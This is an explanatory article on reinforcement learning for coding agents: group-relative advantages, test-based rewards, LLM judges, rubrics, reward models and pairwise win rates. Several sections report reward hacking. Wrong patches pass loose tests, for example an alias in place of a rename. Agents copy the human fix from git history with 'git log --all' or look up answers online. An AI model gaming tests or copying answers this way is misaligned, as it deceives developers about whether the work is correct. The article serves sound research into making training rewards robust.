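# Using LLM judges to train coding agents: pairwise rewards, behaviour checkers and how they are gamed

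## How coding agents are trained, and what tests fail to measure

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to work on software. Given a request, such as a bug report, it searches the codebase, edits files, runs commands and reads their output until it submits a change. Developers usually start with a model that can already write code and improve it by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Much of the score comes from tests, which are small programs that check whether the software behaves as it should. Tests cover only part of what makes a change good, so developers have begun to use other language models, called LLM judges, to assess more of it.

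### One training step

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on the model behind a popular AI code editor, gives the basic vocabulary. The *policy* is the model being trained, viewed as a rule for choosing the next action based on the task and everything that has happened so far. An action makes one or more tool calls, and each call returns a response. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at the task, including every message, tool call and file edit, and its result is the final state of the codebase. The *reward* is the numerical score the rollout receives.

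A task from SWE-rebench, a public collection of problems from real software projects, shows how a step runs. Python 3.11 renamed its `EnumMeta` class to `EnumType`, and in the issue, the maintainers of Amaranth, a hardware-design library, are asked to adopt the new name. The training system copies the repository as it stood before the fix into an isolated container and gives the policy the text of the issue. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a training framework from the data company Snowflake, gives the policy one tool for shell commands and one for editing files, and limits a rollout to 100 turns.

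The policy picks its actions with some randomness, so repeated attempts at the same task differ. Liu and colleagues sample eight attempts, or rollouts, per task on their full datasets, and these eight form a *group*. The system runs the task's tests on each resulting codebase and assigns a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. A rollout that breaks the required format or runs out of turns also earns 0, or −1 in some of the later runs.

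What drives learning is the *advantage*, the difference between a rollout's reward and the average of its group. For rollout $i$ with reward $r_i$, in a group of $G$:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Suppose three of the eight attempts at the Amaranth task pass. The mean is 3/8 = 0.375, so each passing rollout has an advantage of 0.625 and each failing one −0.375. The optimiser then minimises a loss which, without a correction for rollouts from slightly outdated versions of the policy and without the averaging over tokens, looks like this:

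$$L = -\sum_i A_i \sum_t \log \pi(y_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the policy assigns to the token $y_{i,t}$ (a short piece of text) after the history $h_{i,t}$. Lowering $L$ makes the tokens of the three passing rollouts more probable and those of the five failing rollouts less probable. The next step uses other tasks. One update in Arctic-SWE uses 128 rollouts across 16 tasks, and Snowflake reports that the best model from one of its main runs came after 43,520 rollouts.

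Most of these recipes derive from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), whose central idea is to compute advantages within a group. GRPO also divides the advantage by the group's standard deviation. Cursor omits this step, as do Liu and colleagues.

Subtracting the group's mean reward makes the policy learn most from rare successes. A passing attempt has an advantage of 0.875 if it is the only one of eight to pass, but only 0.125 if seven pass. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. In the first 127 updates of one run, Liu and colleagues found 51.6% of rollouts in such groups, with 35.0% in groups where every attempt failed and 16.6% in groups where every attempt passed. Some of the passing attempts were presumably better than others, but a reward of 0 or 1 does not distinguish them. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues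 (2025) argue for adding a learned scorer because test results are sparse and do not separate two attempts that both succeed or both fail.

The signal also doesn't distinguish useful steps from useless ones within a rollout. Every token shares one advantage, so training reinforces a pointless detour on the way to a correct patch as much as the edit that solved the problem. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists this among the main difficulties of the field, since success is usually visible only at the end of a long series of actions. The same paper identifies flaky tests, which pass on one run and fail on the next with no change in the code, as a source of noise in the reward.

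### Wrong patches that pass

Most training tasks of this kind come from changes that human programmers made to open-source projects. Each has an issue, a set of tests and a *gold patch*, the reference fix. Before adding a task, a dataset's builders normally check that the tests fail on the old code and pass with the gold patch. This shows that the tests can distinguish those two versions of the code, but not that they can judge the other patches a policy might write. The tests may misjudge those patches, because the person who wrote them usually had the fix already and wanted to stop the bug from coming back, not to reject bad fixes from other people.

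Liu and colleagues measured on how many coding tasks a wrong patch can earn full reward. They took 21,099 tasks from three public datasets (R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE), of which 17,861 passed the standard check. For each of these, they gave the gold patch, the tests and a shell to an agent built on the open model Qwen3.8-27B. The agent had to write plausible wrong patches that a solver might produce from the issue alone, then run them through the scoring program that computes the reward in training. On 5,351 tasks, 30% of those that passed the check, at least one wrong patch earned full reward.

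The Amaranth task is one of them. Its 20 tests check little more than whether a program can import something called `EnumType`. The auditing agent passed all 20 by adding a single line, `EnumType = EnumMeta`, which gives the class a second name instead of renaming it. A proper rename also passes, so if one of the three successful rollouts in the example above had used the alias, it would have had the same advantage of 0.625 as the two proper renames, and the update would have reinforced all three equally. A task from the image library Pillow has an even weaker test. Users reported that a function for inverting images crashed on pure black-and-white ones. The only test that decides the reward calls the function and discards the result, so a patch that returns the image unchanged earns full reward.

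Tests also reject some correct solutions. On 3,143 tasks (17.6%), the audit found tests that require more than the issue does, typically a detail of the gold patch's implementation. In one task, a tool's help text omitted an option. The auditing agent added the option to the printed text, which was all the issue required, but received a reward of 0 because the test also requires the function to return the text.

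The share of loose tests is a lower bound in one respect, because the auditing agent may have missed shortcuts that would pass. It also counts tasks with at least one hole, which is little guide to how often a policy in training would exploit one. The auditing agent wrote the descriptions of individual patches itself, and nobody independently reran those patches.

Better evidence comes from a training experiment. Liu and colleagues had the tests tightened for tasks where they were too loose, then trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, twice on the same 4,889 tasks, once with the old tests and once with the new. They compared the results on SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark of real bug reports. The model trained with stricter tests solved 59.1% of the problems after 200 steps, while the other model's best score at any checkpoint up to step 350 was 55.5%. Yet the model with stricter tests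 scored lower during training. By step 250 it had solved 29.0% of its tasks on all eight attempts, against 40.9% for the other model. Since the tasks were identical, a good part of that 40.9% must have been wrong solutions that passed the old tests. Most of the paper's comparisons rest on a single run each. This one also used only tasks whose original tests were known to be loose, so the gain on an ordinary mixture would probably be smaller.

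### Would a maintainer merge it?

Better tests would still only check how code behaves. A patch can do exactly what the issue asks and still be hard to read, change ten files where one would do, duplicate a function the project already has, or come with a misleading summary of what the agent did. Maintainers, who look after a project and decide which changes to accept, often reject patches for these reasons.

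The research organisation METR tried to measure how much this matters in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agent-written changes that passed the benchmark's tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistency in their own decisions. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four developers reviewed 296 contributions, and many of their objections were about faulty behaviour rather than style. The rejected patches therefore included both ugly code and code that was wrong in ways the tests missed. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, could not revise their work after feedback. METR does not interpret the result as a basic limit on what agents can do.

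Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, cited METR's experiments when it released a benchmark built around the maintainer's question. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presented the first version in June 2026. More than 20 open-source developers wrote its 150 tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also listed their criteria for accepting a solution. Some criteria are *blockers*, faults that would stop a review outright. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise it passes, and its score is a weighted total of the items on the maintainer's list.

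The grading combines several methods. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an outside description of an updated version, lists hidden tests and the maintainers' criteria. It reports that scores are averaged over five runs and that any run that looked up the solution online gets a zero. The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026) describes some less common checks. The tests that the agent writes must fail on the original, broken code, which catches tests that would pass whatever the code did. A scope check looks for changes that go beyond the task. A language model may also adapt the hidden tests to the names and structure that the agent chose, to avoid the kind of overly strict test that Liu and colleagues found.

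Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, made the tasks larger and put more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that a competent programmer would infer without being told. If a request names a bug in one function and a related function has the same bug, the agent should fix both. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first at launch with 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), from 24 November, lists Opus 5.5 at 47.3%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 46.2%, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol at 43.8% and Cognition's own SWE-2.1 at 41.3%. OpenAI places Sol within half a point of the larger GPT-6.2 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

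Cognition grades its own product on its own benchmark, which is a reason for suspicion. But its earlier model, SWE-2, fell from 50.0% to 23.9% when version 2.0 of the benchmark came out, a much steeper drop than Opus 5.5's, and this counts somewhat in Cognition's favour. The best published scores are still below half of the available points.

### Language models as judges

FrontierCode measures finished models, and its method would be hard to use in training. At 40 hours per task, writing criteria for the 17,861 tasks in the Arctic-SWE audit would take more than 700,000 hours of expert work. People also couldn't read all the output, because a training run produces tens of thousands of patches and METR's four reviewers reviewed 296.

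An LLM judge takes over some of this reading. It is a language model that receives all or part of a rollout and returns a verdict that becomes part of the reward. Developers use these judges in three ways.

*Pointwise judging* scores one rollout by itself, often against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria that the judge marks one by one. For the Amaranth task, one criterion might be that the class itself has the new name. The rollout with the one-line alias would lose that point even though it passes all 20 tests.

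In *pairwise judging*, the judge sees two rollouts for the same task and picks the better one. Nobody has to define good code in advance, because the judge only has to prefer the full rename to the alias. A rollout's *win rate* over many comparisons can then serve as its reward. This also lets the policy learn from a group where every attempt passes the tests.

A *behaviour checker* looks for one named fault, such as a closing message that reports tests the agent never ran, and triggers a penalty when it finds it. A simple rule can catch some faults, so the checker need not be a language model. In training, Cursor uses rewards for coding style and communication, and penalises poor tool use, such as creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. It also monitors the model during training and adds further rewards when bad habits appear. One such habit was leaving long stretches of reasoning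 in code comments.

### Reward hacking

Every addition to the reward is also one more thing the model can exploit. *Reward hacking* means earning reward through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. It can develop without any intent to cheat. If a few rollouts take a shortcut by chance and score above their group's average, the next update makes that shortcut more likely.

Snowflake's engineers saw this happen with the project history kept by the version-control program Git. Training containers often include the full history, including the later commit in which the human programmers fixed the bug. An agent can find that commit with `git log --all`, copy the fix, pass every test and receive the full reward without diagnosing anything. Stricter tests would not help, because the copied patch is correct. In a run with a nine-billion-parameter model and the history left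 in place, the share of rollouts in which the model searched the history rose from about 5% to 99% within 200 steps.

The same flaw distorts evaluation. Liu and colleagues inspected 60 attempts by Qwen3.8-27B at SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. In 19 of them, the agent had taken the answer from the history or the internet, which raised its success rate from 50% to 65%. After deleting the later history and cutting off the network, they found no further cases.

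## Scoring one attempt at a time: rubrics and reward models

The simplest way to use an LLM judge is to show it one attempt and turn its answer into a number. These pointwise judges differ in what they receive, what question they answer, and whether they were trained to judge.

### From an attempt to a number

At a minimum, the judge receives the issue and the *diff*, which lists the lines the patch adds and removes. Judging from a diff takes little compute, but the diff omits most of the surrounding code. If a patch changes a function's arguments, for example, the judge cannot check whether other files still call the function the old way.

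Some judges also receive the whole rollout, which shows how the agent found the bug and what happened when it ran the code, but this extra evidence can mislead them. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) withhold the rollout from their judge because earlier research found that an agent's written reasoning can sway the verdict. A judge trained on one agent's rollouts may also do poorly on another's. In *Scalable Supervising Software Agents with Patch Reasoner*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested three such judges on patches from four other agents, and the judges were right 58.5% to 61.9% of the time. R4P, a judge they trained to read only the issue and a set of competing patches, was right 72.2% of the time.

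A third option is to let the judge search the repository. In *Dockerless*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a judge that first writes two to four questions about the fix, such as where it should take effect and what else it might break. Sub-agents search the code for answers with read-only commands, and the judge decides after reading what they found. The judge also receives the reference patch, so it works only on tasks that somebody has already solved.

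The judge's answer can take several forms. A common one is a written analysis followed by a grade from one to five. Another is a single word, YES or NO, in reply to the question of whether the attempt resolved the issue. The scoring program then ignores the word itself and looks up how strongly the model favoured each answer. If $\ell_y$ and $\ell_n$ are the log-probabilities of YES and NO, the score is

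$$r = \frac{e^{\ell_y}}{e^{\ell_y} + e^{\ell_n}}$$

A one-word answer can be turned into a finely graded score by using the probabilities the model gives to YES and NO. If it gives YES 0.60 and NO 0.20, with the rest on other words, the score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75.

With a rubric, the judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the program adds up the weights. If criterion $i$ has weight $w_i$, and $s_i$ is 1 when the patch meets it and 0 otherwise, then

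$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose a rubric for the Amaranth task has four criteria: the class itself has the new name (weight 3), code that uses the old name still works (weight 3), the project's own code uses the new name (weight 2), and the patch leaves unrelated code alone (weight 1). The one-line alias meets only the second and fourth criteria, so it scores 4/9, or 0.44. A proper rename scores 1, although the tests gave both patches the same reward.

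### Prompted judges and trained reward models

A *prompted judge* is a general-purpose model with instructions. Developers can change its criteria by rewriting the prompt, and it can explain its verdicts. Developers train a *reward model* on labelled attempts to produce a score. It can be smaller and faster, but what it measures depends on its labels.

Training a model to judge does not guarantee a better judge. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 26 models on competition-style programming problems and found that Qwen3-8B, a small general model that reasons before answering, could beat specially trained judges of up to 70 billion parameters. In most of those tests, the model had to choose between two answers.

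Zeng and colleagues compared judges on 776 attempts at repository tasks. They measured AUC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen successful attempt above a randomly chosen failed one. A perfect judge has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. On the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a prompted GPT-5.4 reached 0.759, while four trained open-source judges ranged from 0.486 to 0.667. Dockerless, which has only nine billion parameters, reached 0.810. Searching the repository explains about half of its lead over GPT-5.4, since it still reached 0.783 without searching. The rest presumably comes from its training and the reference patch.

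### SWE-RM

SWE-RM, which Shum and colleagues published in December 2025, is a reward model that takes the whole rollout and the final patch as input and outputs YES or NO. It is based on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, of which about three billion are active at a time.

To train SWE-RM, Shum and colleagues collected more than 400,000 rollouts by two of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder models and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, on tasks from four public datasets. They kept about 100,000 after removing incomplete and faulty ones. The labels came from running each task's tests, so SWE-RM learned to predict test results. Something like the Amaranth alias is therefore labelled YES if loose tests accept it. The team dropped tasks that no attempt had solved, since overly strict tests are a typical cause, but this filter does not catch loose tests. They expect a large and varied dataset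 to average out the remaining errors.

The reward model needed enough training data and a long enough context window. With fewer than 5,000 training examples, letting it choose from more attempts could lower the success rate. A larger pool contains more unusual attempts, and the model picks a bad one if it mistakenly gives it the highest score. A version with a 32,000-token context could score only 12.5% of rollouts because the rest did not fit. With a 256,000-token context, it could score them all.

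Shum and colleagues first used SWE-RM to choose among finished attempts. The coding model tried each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified 32 times, and the attempt that SWE-RM scored highest became its answer. This raised Qwen3-Coder-Flash's success rate from 51.6% to 62.0%, and that of the larger Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6%. The best competing method, which ran tests written by a model, reached 54.6% and 67.6%. This kind of selection leaves the coding model unchanged and requires 32 attempts for each answer.

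The team then used the score as a reward in reinforcement learning, with 16 rollouts per task. A rollout that passed the tests earned 1 plus its SWE-RM score, one that failed them earned the score alone, and an unfinished one earned the score minus 0.5. The resulting model solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, against 51.8% for one trained on tests alone. Training on SWE-RM's score without tests improved the model faster at first but gave a weaker final result. The size of the three-point gain is uncertain, because it amounts to 15 tasks out of 500 and the paper shows one training curve for each reward. The combined reward also gave the best results on four other benchmarks, about two points above tests alone.

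### Why a good selector can be a bad reward

Early in the project, Shum and colleagues had two reward models, verifiers A and B, that seemed equally good. When choosing among finished attempts, A improved the success rate by 4.7 points and B by 4.5. When they were used as rewards, the policy improved smoothly with A, but training with B became unstable and eventually collapsed.

Choosing the best attempt depends only on which one ranks highest, but reinforcement learning uses every score in the group. Suppose two judges score a group of two correct and two wrong attempts as follows, with an average of 0.5 from the first judge and 0.6 from the second.

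| Rollout | First judge: score | Advantage | Second judge: score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | +0.4 | 0.9 | +0.3 |
| Correct | 0.8 | +0.3 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.7 | +0.1 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

Both judges score a correct rollout highest. But an update based on the second judge's scores discourages the other correct rollout more than any other in the group, and encourages an incorrect one.

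Verifier A is better than verifier B at *discrimination*, the ability to score correct attempts above wrong ones throughout the range. AUC measures this ability, and it was 0.764 for A and 0.669 for B. When a correct attempt was paired with a wrong one, A therefore put the two in the wrong order about 24% of the time and B about 33%.

The verifiers also differed in *calibration*, the match between a score and the real chance of success. Among attempts that a well-calibrated judge scores at 0.9, nine in ten are correct. If only six in ten are, the judge is overconfident. To measure this, Shum and colleagues sort the scores into ten bins and compute the expected calibration error:

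$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of attempts in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number of attempts, $\text{acc}_m$ is the share of attempts in the bin that are correct, and $\text{conf}_m$ is the average score of all attempts in the bin. The error was 0.077 for verifier A and 0.210 for verifier B.

Shum and colleagues argue mathematically that both faults damage training, using a simple form of reinforcement learning in which the raw score multiplies the update. Subtracting the group's average from each score makes calibration somewhat less important than their argument suggests. If a judge scores every rollout 0.2 too high, the average also rises by 0.2 and the advantages stay the same. Miscalibration does harm when the error differs between rollouts in the same group, and these differences also tend to put the rollouts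 in the wrong order.

The experiment does not show which fault caused the collapse, because verifier B was worse on both. Each verifier was trained on 20,000 examples, but A's had two successes for every failure and came from several coding models and datasets, while B's had four failures for every success and came from one outside model on one dataset. In a later run, training with another poorly calibrated reward model left the policy at 21.0% on a multilingual benchmark, compared with 33.3% for training on tests alone. Although the cause is uncertain, a developer who checks a judge only by how well it picks winners can miss the faults that ruin a training run.

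### Rubrics written by an agent

A reward model such as SWE-RM gives a score without a reason. Raghavendra and colleagues at Scale AI designed Agentic Rubrics to give a score that people can inspect. An agent, here Claude Sonnet 4.5, first explores the repository for up to 30 turns and writes a list of criteria. It can read the code and existing tests, but not the reference patch or the hidden tests that decide the result. A separate judge, GPT-5, then grades each patch against the list without running any code.

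The criteria fall into four groups. *File change* covers whether the edits are small and in the right place, and *spec alignment* covers whether the patch does what the issue requires. *Integrity* covers shortcuts and collateral damage, such as weakened tests or mass renaming. *Runtime* covers how the code will probably behave when it runs. Each criterion has a weight from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (essential).

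The researchers tested the method by using it to choose one of 16 attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task. The table shows the share of tasks the chosen patches solved, for each of the two models that wrote patches.

| Selection method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to an agent's own fix | 35.0% | 49.6% |
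| Judge with only the issue and patch | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Agentic Rubrics | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The rubrics beat the next best method by 3.5 and 4.0 points, and closed a little more than half of the gap between choosing at random and choosing perfectly. Writing a rubric cost about $0.25 per task, and scoring a patch cost about a third of a cent.

Much of the gain comes from knowledge of the repository. When the same model wrote rubrics from the issue alone, success fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B and 1.4 for Qwen3-Coder. For Qwen3-32B, that is slightly worse than using no rubric. One rubric written without repository access had the judge check whether a patch "targets code paths handling relational operators in the parser", which is so vague that the judge has to guess. With access, the agent wrote a rubric that required a `visit_Compare` method in a named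 class. This is much easier to check, but a correct patch that solved the problem somewhere else would fail.

The scores agree well with the tests, with an AUC of 0.886. Passing patches mostly scored between 0.85 and 1.0, and failing ones often scored around 0.4 to 0.5. This AUC pools patches from all tasks, so a judge gets some credit for recognising which tasks are easy, but training depends on comparisons within one task. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) measured those comparisons with a modified version of the method, on 7,291 patches from fifteen coding systems. The average AUC within a task was 0.826. The scores ranked every passing patch above every failing one on 27% of the tasks, and did no better than chance on 9%.

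Rubrics can catch problems that tests miss. Raghavendra and colleagues looked at patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric, and found that 54% of the failed criteria pointed to a real concern, such as a fix that hid the symptom but not the cause. The other 46% were redundant, too specific or otherwise unhelpful. GPT-5 both graded the patches and classified the failed criteria, so human reviewers might have classified them differently.

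### From choosing patches to training

All of these results for Agentic Rubrics come from choosing among finished patches. Raghavendra and colleagues leave training a coding agent with the scores to future work, and name reward hacking and the policy's changing behaviour among the difficulties. The comparison of verifiers A and B is a good reason not to assume that success in selection will carry over to training.

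Related methods have come closer to training. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, used human-written rubrics describing good and bad working habits to choose which rollouts to fine-tune a model on. The model got better final test results than one fine-tuned on rollouts selected by tests alone. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) describes an agent that, like Scale's, writes weighted criteria for each issue, but some of these criteria concern the process, such as whether the coding agent repeats useless checks. A reward model uses the criteria to guide the coding agent's steps.

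The clearest evidence that a judge can replace tests in reinforcement learning comes from judges without rubrics. Zeng and colleagues trained the same nine-billion-parameter coding model three times, once each with rewards from tests, Dockerless and DeepSWE Verifier, an earlier reward model.

| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 60.6% | 47.7% | 35.3% |
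| DeepSWE Verifier | 60.6% | 47.3% | 34.1% |
| Dockerless | 62.0% | 50.0% | 35.2% |
| Tests | 62.4% | 51.3% | 35.7% |

Training with Dockerless worked nearly as well as training with tests on all three benchmarks, while training with the weaker judge brought no improvement. But the tests added only 0.4 to 3.6 points, so coming close to them took little improvement. On SWE-bench Pro, the model trained with Dockerless did no better than the one it started from.

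Xu and colleagues saw a larger gain from a lower starting point. They trained a simple agent, which could search and edit code but not run it, with R4P as its only source of reward. Its success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose by ten points to 26.2%. R4P takes less than a second per patch, while running the tests takes 50 seconds on average. Both judges still depend on tests indirectly, because their training labels came from running tests. But they save the work of building a test environment for every new task.

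Judging code without running it can also miss faults that running it would expose. Gerek and colleagues describe a patch to the astronomy library Astropy that scored 0.943 even though it contained a badly formed line that stopped the program from loading.

### Where absolute scores run out

A pointwise score is most useful if 0.8 means the same thing every time, but in practice the scale varies. When Gerek and colleagues had the same agent write a new rubric for the same task, a patch's score changed by about 0.11 on average. Some of this is harmless in training, because subtracting a group's average score removes any shift that affects the whole group equally. But the order of the patches also changed, much more than when the judge rescored them with the same rubric. Scores can be inconsistent even under one rubric. Four patches to the web framework Django made only the same change to a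 file-permission setting, but three scored 0.76 and one scored 0.24.

A judge with fixed weights learned from the attempts of earlier models, and Xu and colleagues warn that its scores may stop reflecting real quality as the policy improves. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes this as a cycle in which a judge guides training until the policy becomes too capable for it to judge well, and developers have to improve the judge before progress can resume.

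Scores also bunch together. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 grade answers to general chat questions from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 values and gave both answers the same grade in 67% of pairs that answered the same question. Its grades correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same question. Much of the overall correlation reflected which questions tended to get good answers, which doesn't help rank the attempts in a group.

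Small differences between the scores of good patches can also mislead training. Suppose four correct patches score 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.93. For patches that score above 0.8, Gerek and colleagues found that repeated scoring with the same rubric gives a standard deviation of 0.012, so a gap of 0.02 can easily be chance. Subtracting the group's average gives the last patch an advantage of −0.015, which has little effect. But GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, as do Shum and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues. The advantage then becomes −1.73, and the policy learns to avoid a correct solution because of noise.

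This matters more as agents improve. In the patches that Gerek and colleagues examined, the average scores of passing and failing patches differed by 0.480 for the weakest coding system but only 0.062 for the strongest. Overall, 17.9% of failing patches scored at least as high as the average passing one. Some of these failing patches may have deserved their high scores. In another Django task, nine patches handled the reported crash sensibly and scored 1.0, but failed because the test required a particular return value that wasn't in the issue. Even so, when a strong policy produces a group of attempts that mostly look good, scoring them one by one gives little indication of which is better.

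Judges can predict people's preferences more accurately when they compare two pieces of code directly than when they score each one separately. *CriterAlign* (2026) tested how well judges predict which of two pieces of code people prefer. With one method, judges that scored each piece separately against a rubric were right in 47.5% to 50.3% of cases. A second method reached at most 55.0% with separate scoring, and 61.8% when the judge compared the two pieces directly on each criterion.

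## Comparing an attempt with many alternatives

Comparing attempts directly also separates many that would tie if a judge scored them one by one. Jiang and colleagues had the model DeepCoder-14B score code answers from 1 to 5, then looked at pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The two answers tied in 56% of pairs, while the correct one scored higher in 27% and lower in 17%.

*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) reports a similar result outside coding. Both judges were more accurate when they compared items than when they scored them. One judge gave so many items a 0 or a 9 that half of all pairs tied, but only 2.7% tied when it ranked the same items. But fewer ties help only if the differences are real, because a judge that has to pick a winner will pick one even between two identical patches.

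### From verdicts to a win rate

The training system first decides which rollouts in a group to compare. For each chosen pair, it gives the judge the issue and both patches and asks which patch is better. It then repeats the question with the patches in the opposite order, because many judges lean towards the answer in a particular position. When all the verdicts are in, the system counts them. If rollout $i$ takes part in $n_i$ verdicts and wins $w_i$ of them, its reward is

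$$r_i = \frac{w_i}{n_i}$$

with a tie counting as half a win.

The judge can compare more than the patches. *AgentLens* (2026), a system for evaluating finished coding agents, gives its judge the full record of two agents' work and an independent review of each, and limits each comparison to one aspect of the work. The judge can also report how strongly it prefers one attempt. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which trains agents to handle private information, compares all the pairs in a group and has the judge rate its preference between −2 and +2.

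Suppose a group has four rollouts for the Amaranth task, and all four pass the tests. Rollout A renames the class, keeps the old name working and updates the project's own code. B does the same but misses some of the project's uses of the old name. C adds the one-line alias and updates a few uses, and D adds only the alias. Four rollouts form six pairs, so showing each pair in both orders takes 12 calls, and each rollout appears in six of them.

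| Rollout | Wins against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Total | Win rate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0.83 | +0.33 |
| B | 1 | – | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.67 | +0.17 |
| C | 0 | 1 | – | 1 | 2 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | 1 | 0.17 | −0.33 |

When two patches were close in quality, the judge's answer changed with the order in which they were presented, so each patch won once. All four advantages would be zero if the reward came from tests alone, but with win rates the update encourages A most and discourages D most.

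The average win rate in this group is 0.5, and it would be 0.5 for any other group too. Each verdict produces exactly one win, so a full round robin (every rollout against every other) in both orders produces $G(G-1)$ wins. Each rollout takes part in $2(G-1)$ verdicts, which gives

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} r_i = \frac{G(G-1)}{G \cdot 2(G-1)} = \frac{1}{2}$$

A group of four excellent patches and a group of four that break the project both average 0.5, and the least bad broken patch can score 0.83, the same as A. The training system therefore needs another way to tell whether the whole group is any good, such as tests or comparisons with fixed reference solutions.

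For the same reason, the average reward stays flat however much the policy improves. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the training reward only to check that the computation is working, and measures progress on a separate benchmark.

A win rate is also a poor measure of how much the patches differ in quality. If a judge ranks the patches consistently, the win rates of 16 rollouts are spread evenly from 0 to 1, whether the patches differ a lot or only slightly. If the judge cannot tell the patches apart and picks at random, the win rates stay near 0.5. With 30 verdicts per rollout, their standard deviation is about 0.09, compared with 0.31 for a consistent ranking. Random verdicts therefore produce small advantages, which limits their effect on training. GRPO removes this protection when it divides by the group's standard deviation, because that scales both sets of win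 rates to the same spread.

### Choosing the opponents

The number of judge calls depends on which rollouts meet.

| Design | Calls for a group of $G$ | Calls for $G = 16$ |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring each rollout once | $G$ | 16 |
| Round robin, one order | $G(G-1)/2$ | 120 |
| Round robin, both orders | $G(G-1)$ | 240 |
| Four random opponents each, both orders | $8G$ | 128 |
| One rollout as everyone's opponent, both orders | $2(G-1)$ | 30 |
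| One knockout tournament, one order | $G-1$ | 15 |
| Two fixed references, one order | $2G$ | 32 |

The number of judge calls in a round robin grows with the square of the group size. The Arctic-SWE run of 43,520 rollouts, in groups of eight, would have needed about 305,000 calls to compare every pair in both orders. The calls are also long if the judge reads whole rollouts. In a group of 16, comparing every pair in both orders means reading each rollout 30 times. If the average rollout has 70,000 tokens, the judge reads 33.6 million tokens per task, compared with 1.1 million for reading each rollout once. Comparing only the diffs takes far fewer tokens. *Think Before You Score* (2026), on image generation, instead uses comparisons to train a reward model, which then scores each image separately while the policy trains.

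Comparing each rollout with only a few others takes fewer judge calls, but some rollouts draw harder opponents than others by luck. If each of 16 rollouts draws four opponents and the judge sees each pair in both orders, the system makes 128 calls. It needs only 64 if every rollout is in exactly four pairs and each verdict counts for both sides. Even if the judge never makes a mistake, a rollout that would beat eight of its 15 possible opponents has a 23% chance of beating at most one of the four it draws, which would make it look like one of the worst in the group.

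*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes a design that picks one rollout at random and compares all the others with it in both orders, so a group of 16 needs 30 calls. No rollout gains an advantage from facing a weaker opponent than the others, but the results depend heavily on which rollout is picked. If it is the worst of the group, the other 15 all beat it, and a count of wins cannot separate them. The method reduces this problem by using scores from each comparison.

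A knockout tournament needs even fewer calls. With one call per match, it takes 15 calls to pick a winner from 16 rollouts. But half of the rollouts are eliminated after a single match, and the second-best may be among them if it meets the best in the first round. Repeating the tournament with a new draw reduces the effect of luck, but each repeat takes another 15 calls.

Fixed references don't change with the policy, so the average win rate against them can rise during training, and the reward shows whether a whole group of attempts is good. *Training AI to Paint with Code* (Narreddi, 2026) describes a small project that used fixed references. A Qwen model wrote JavaScript programs that painted flowers, and Narreddi rated 1,664 generated images by hand to build a pool of 581 references. A judge compared each new painting with two references drawn at random, and the share of comparisons the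 painting won made up 60% of the reward.

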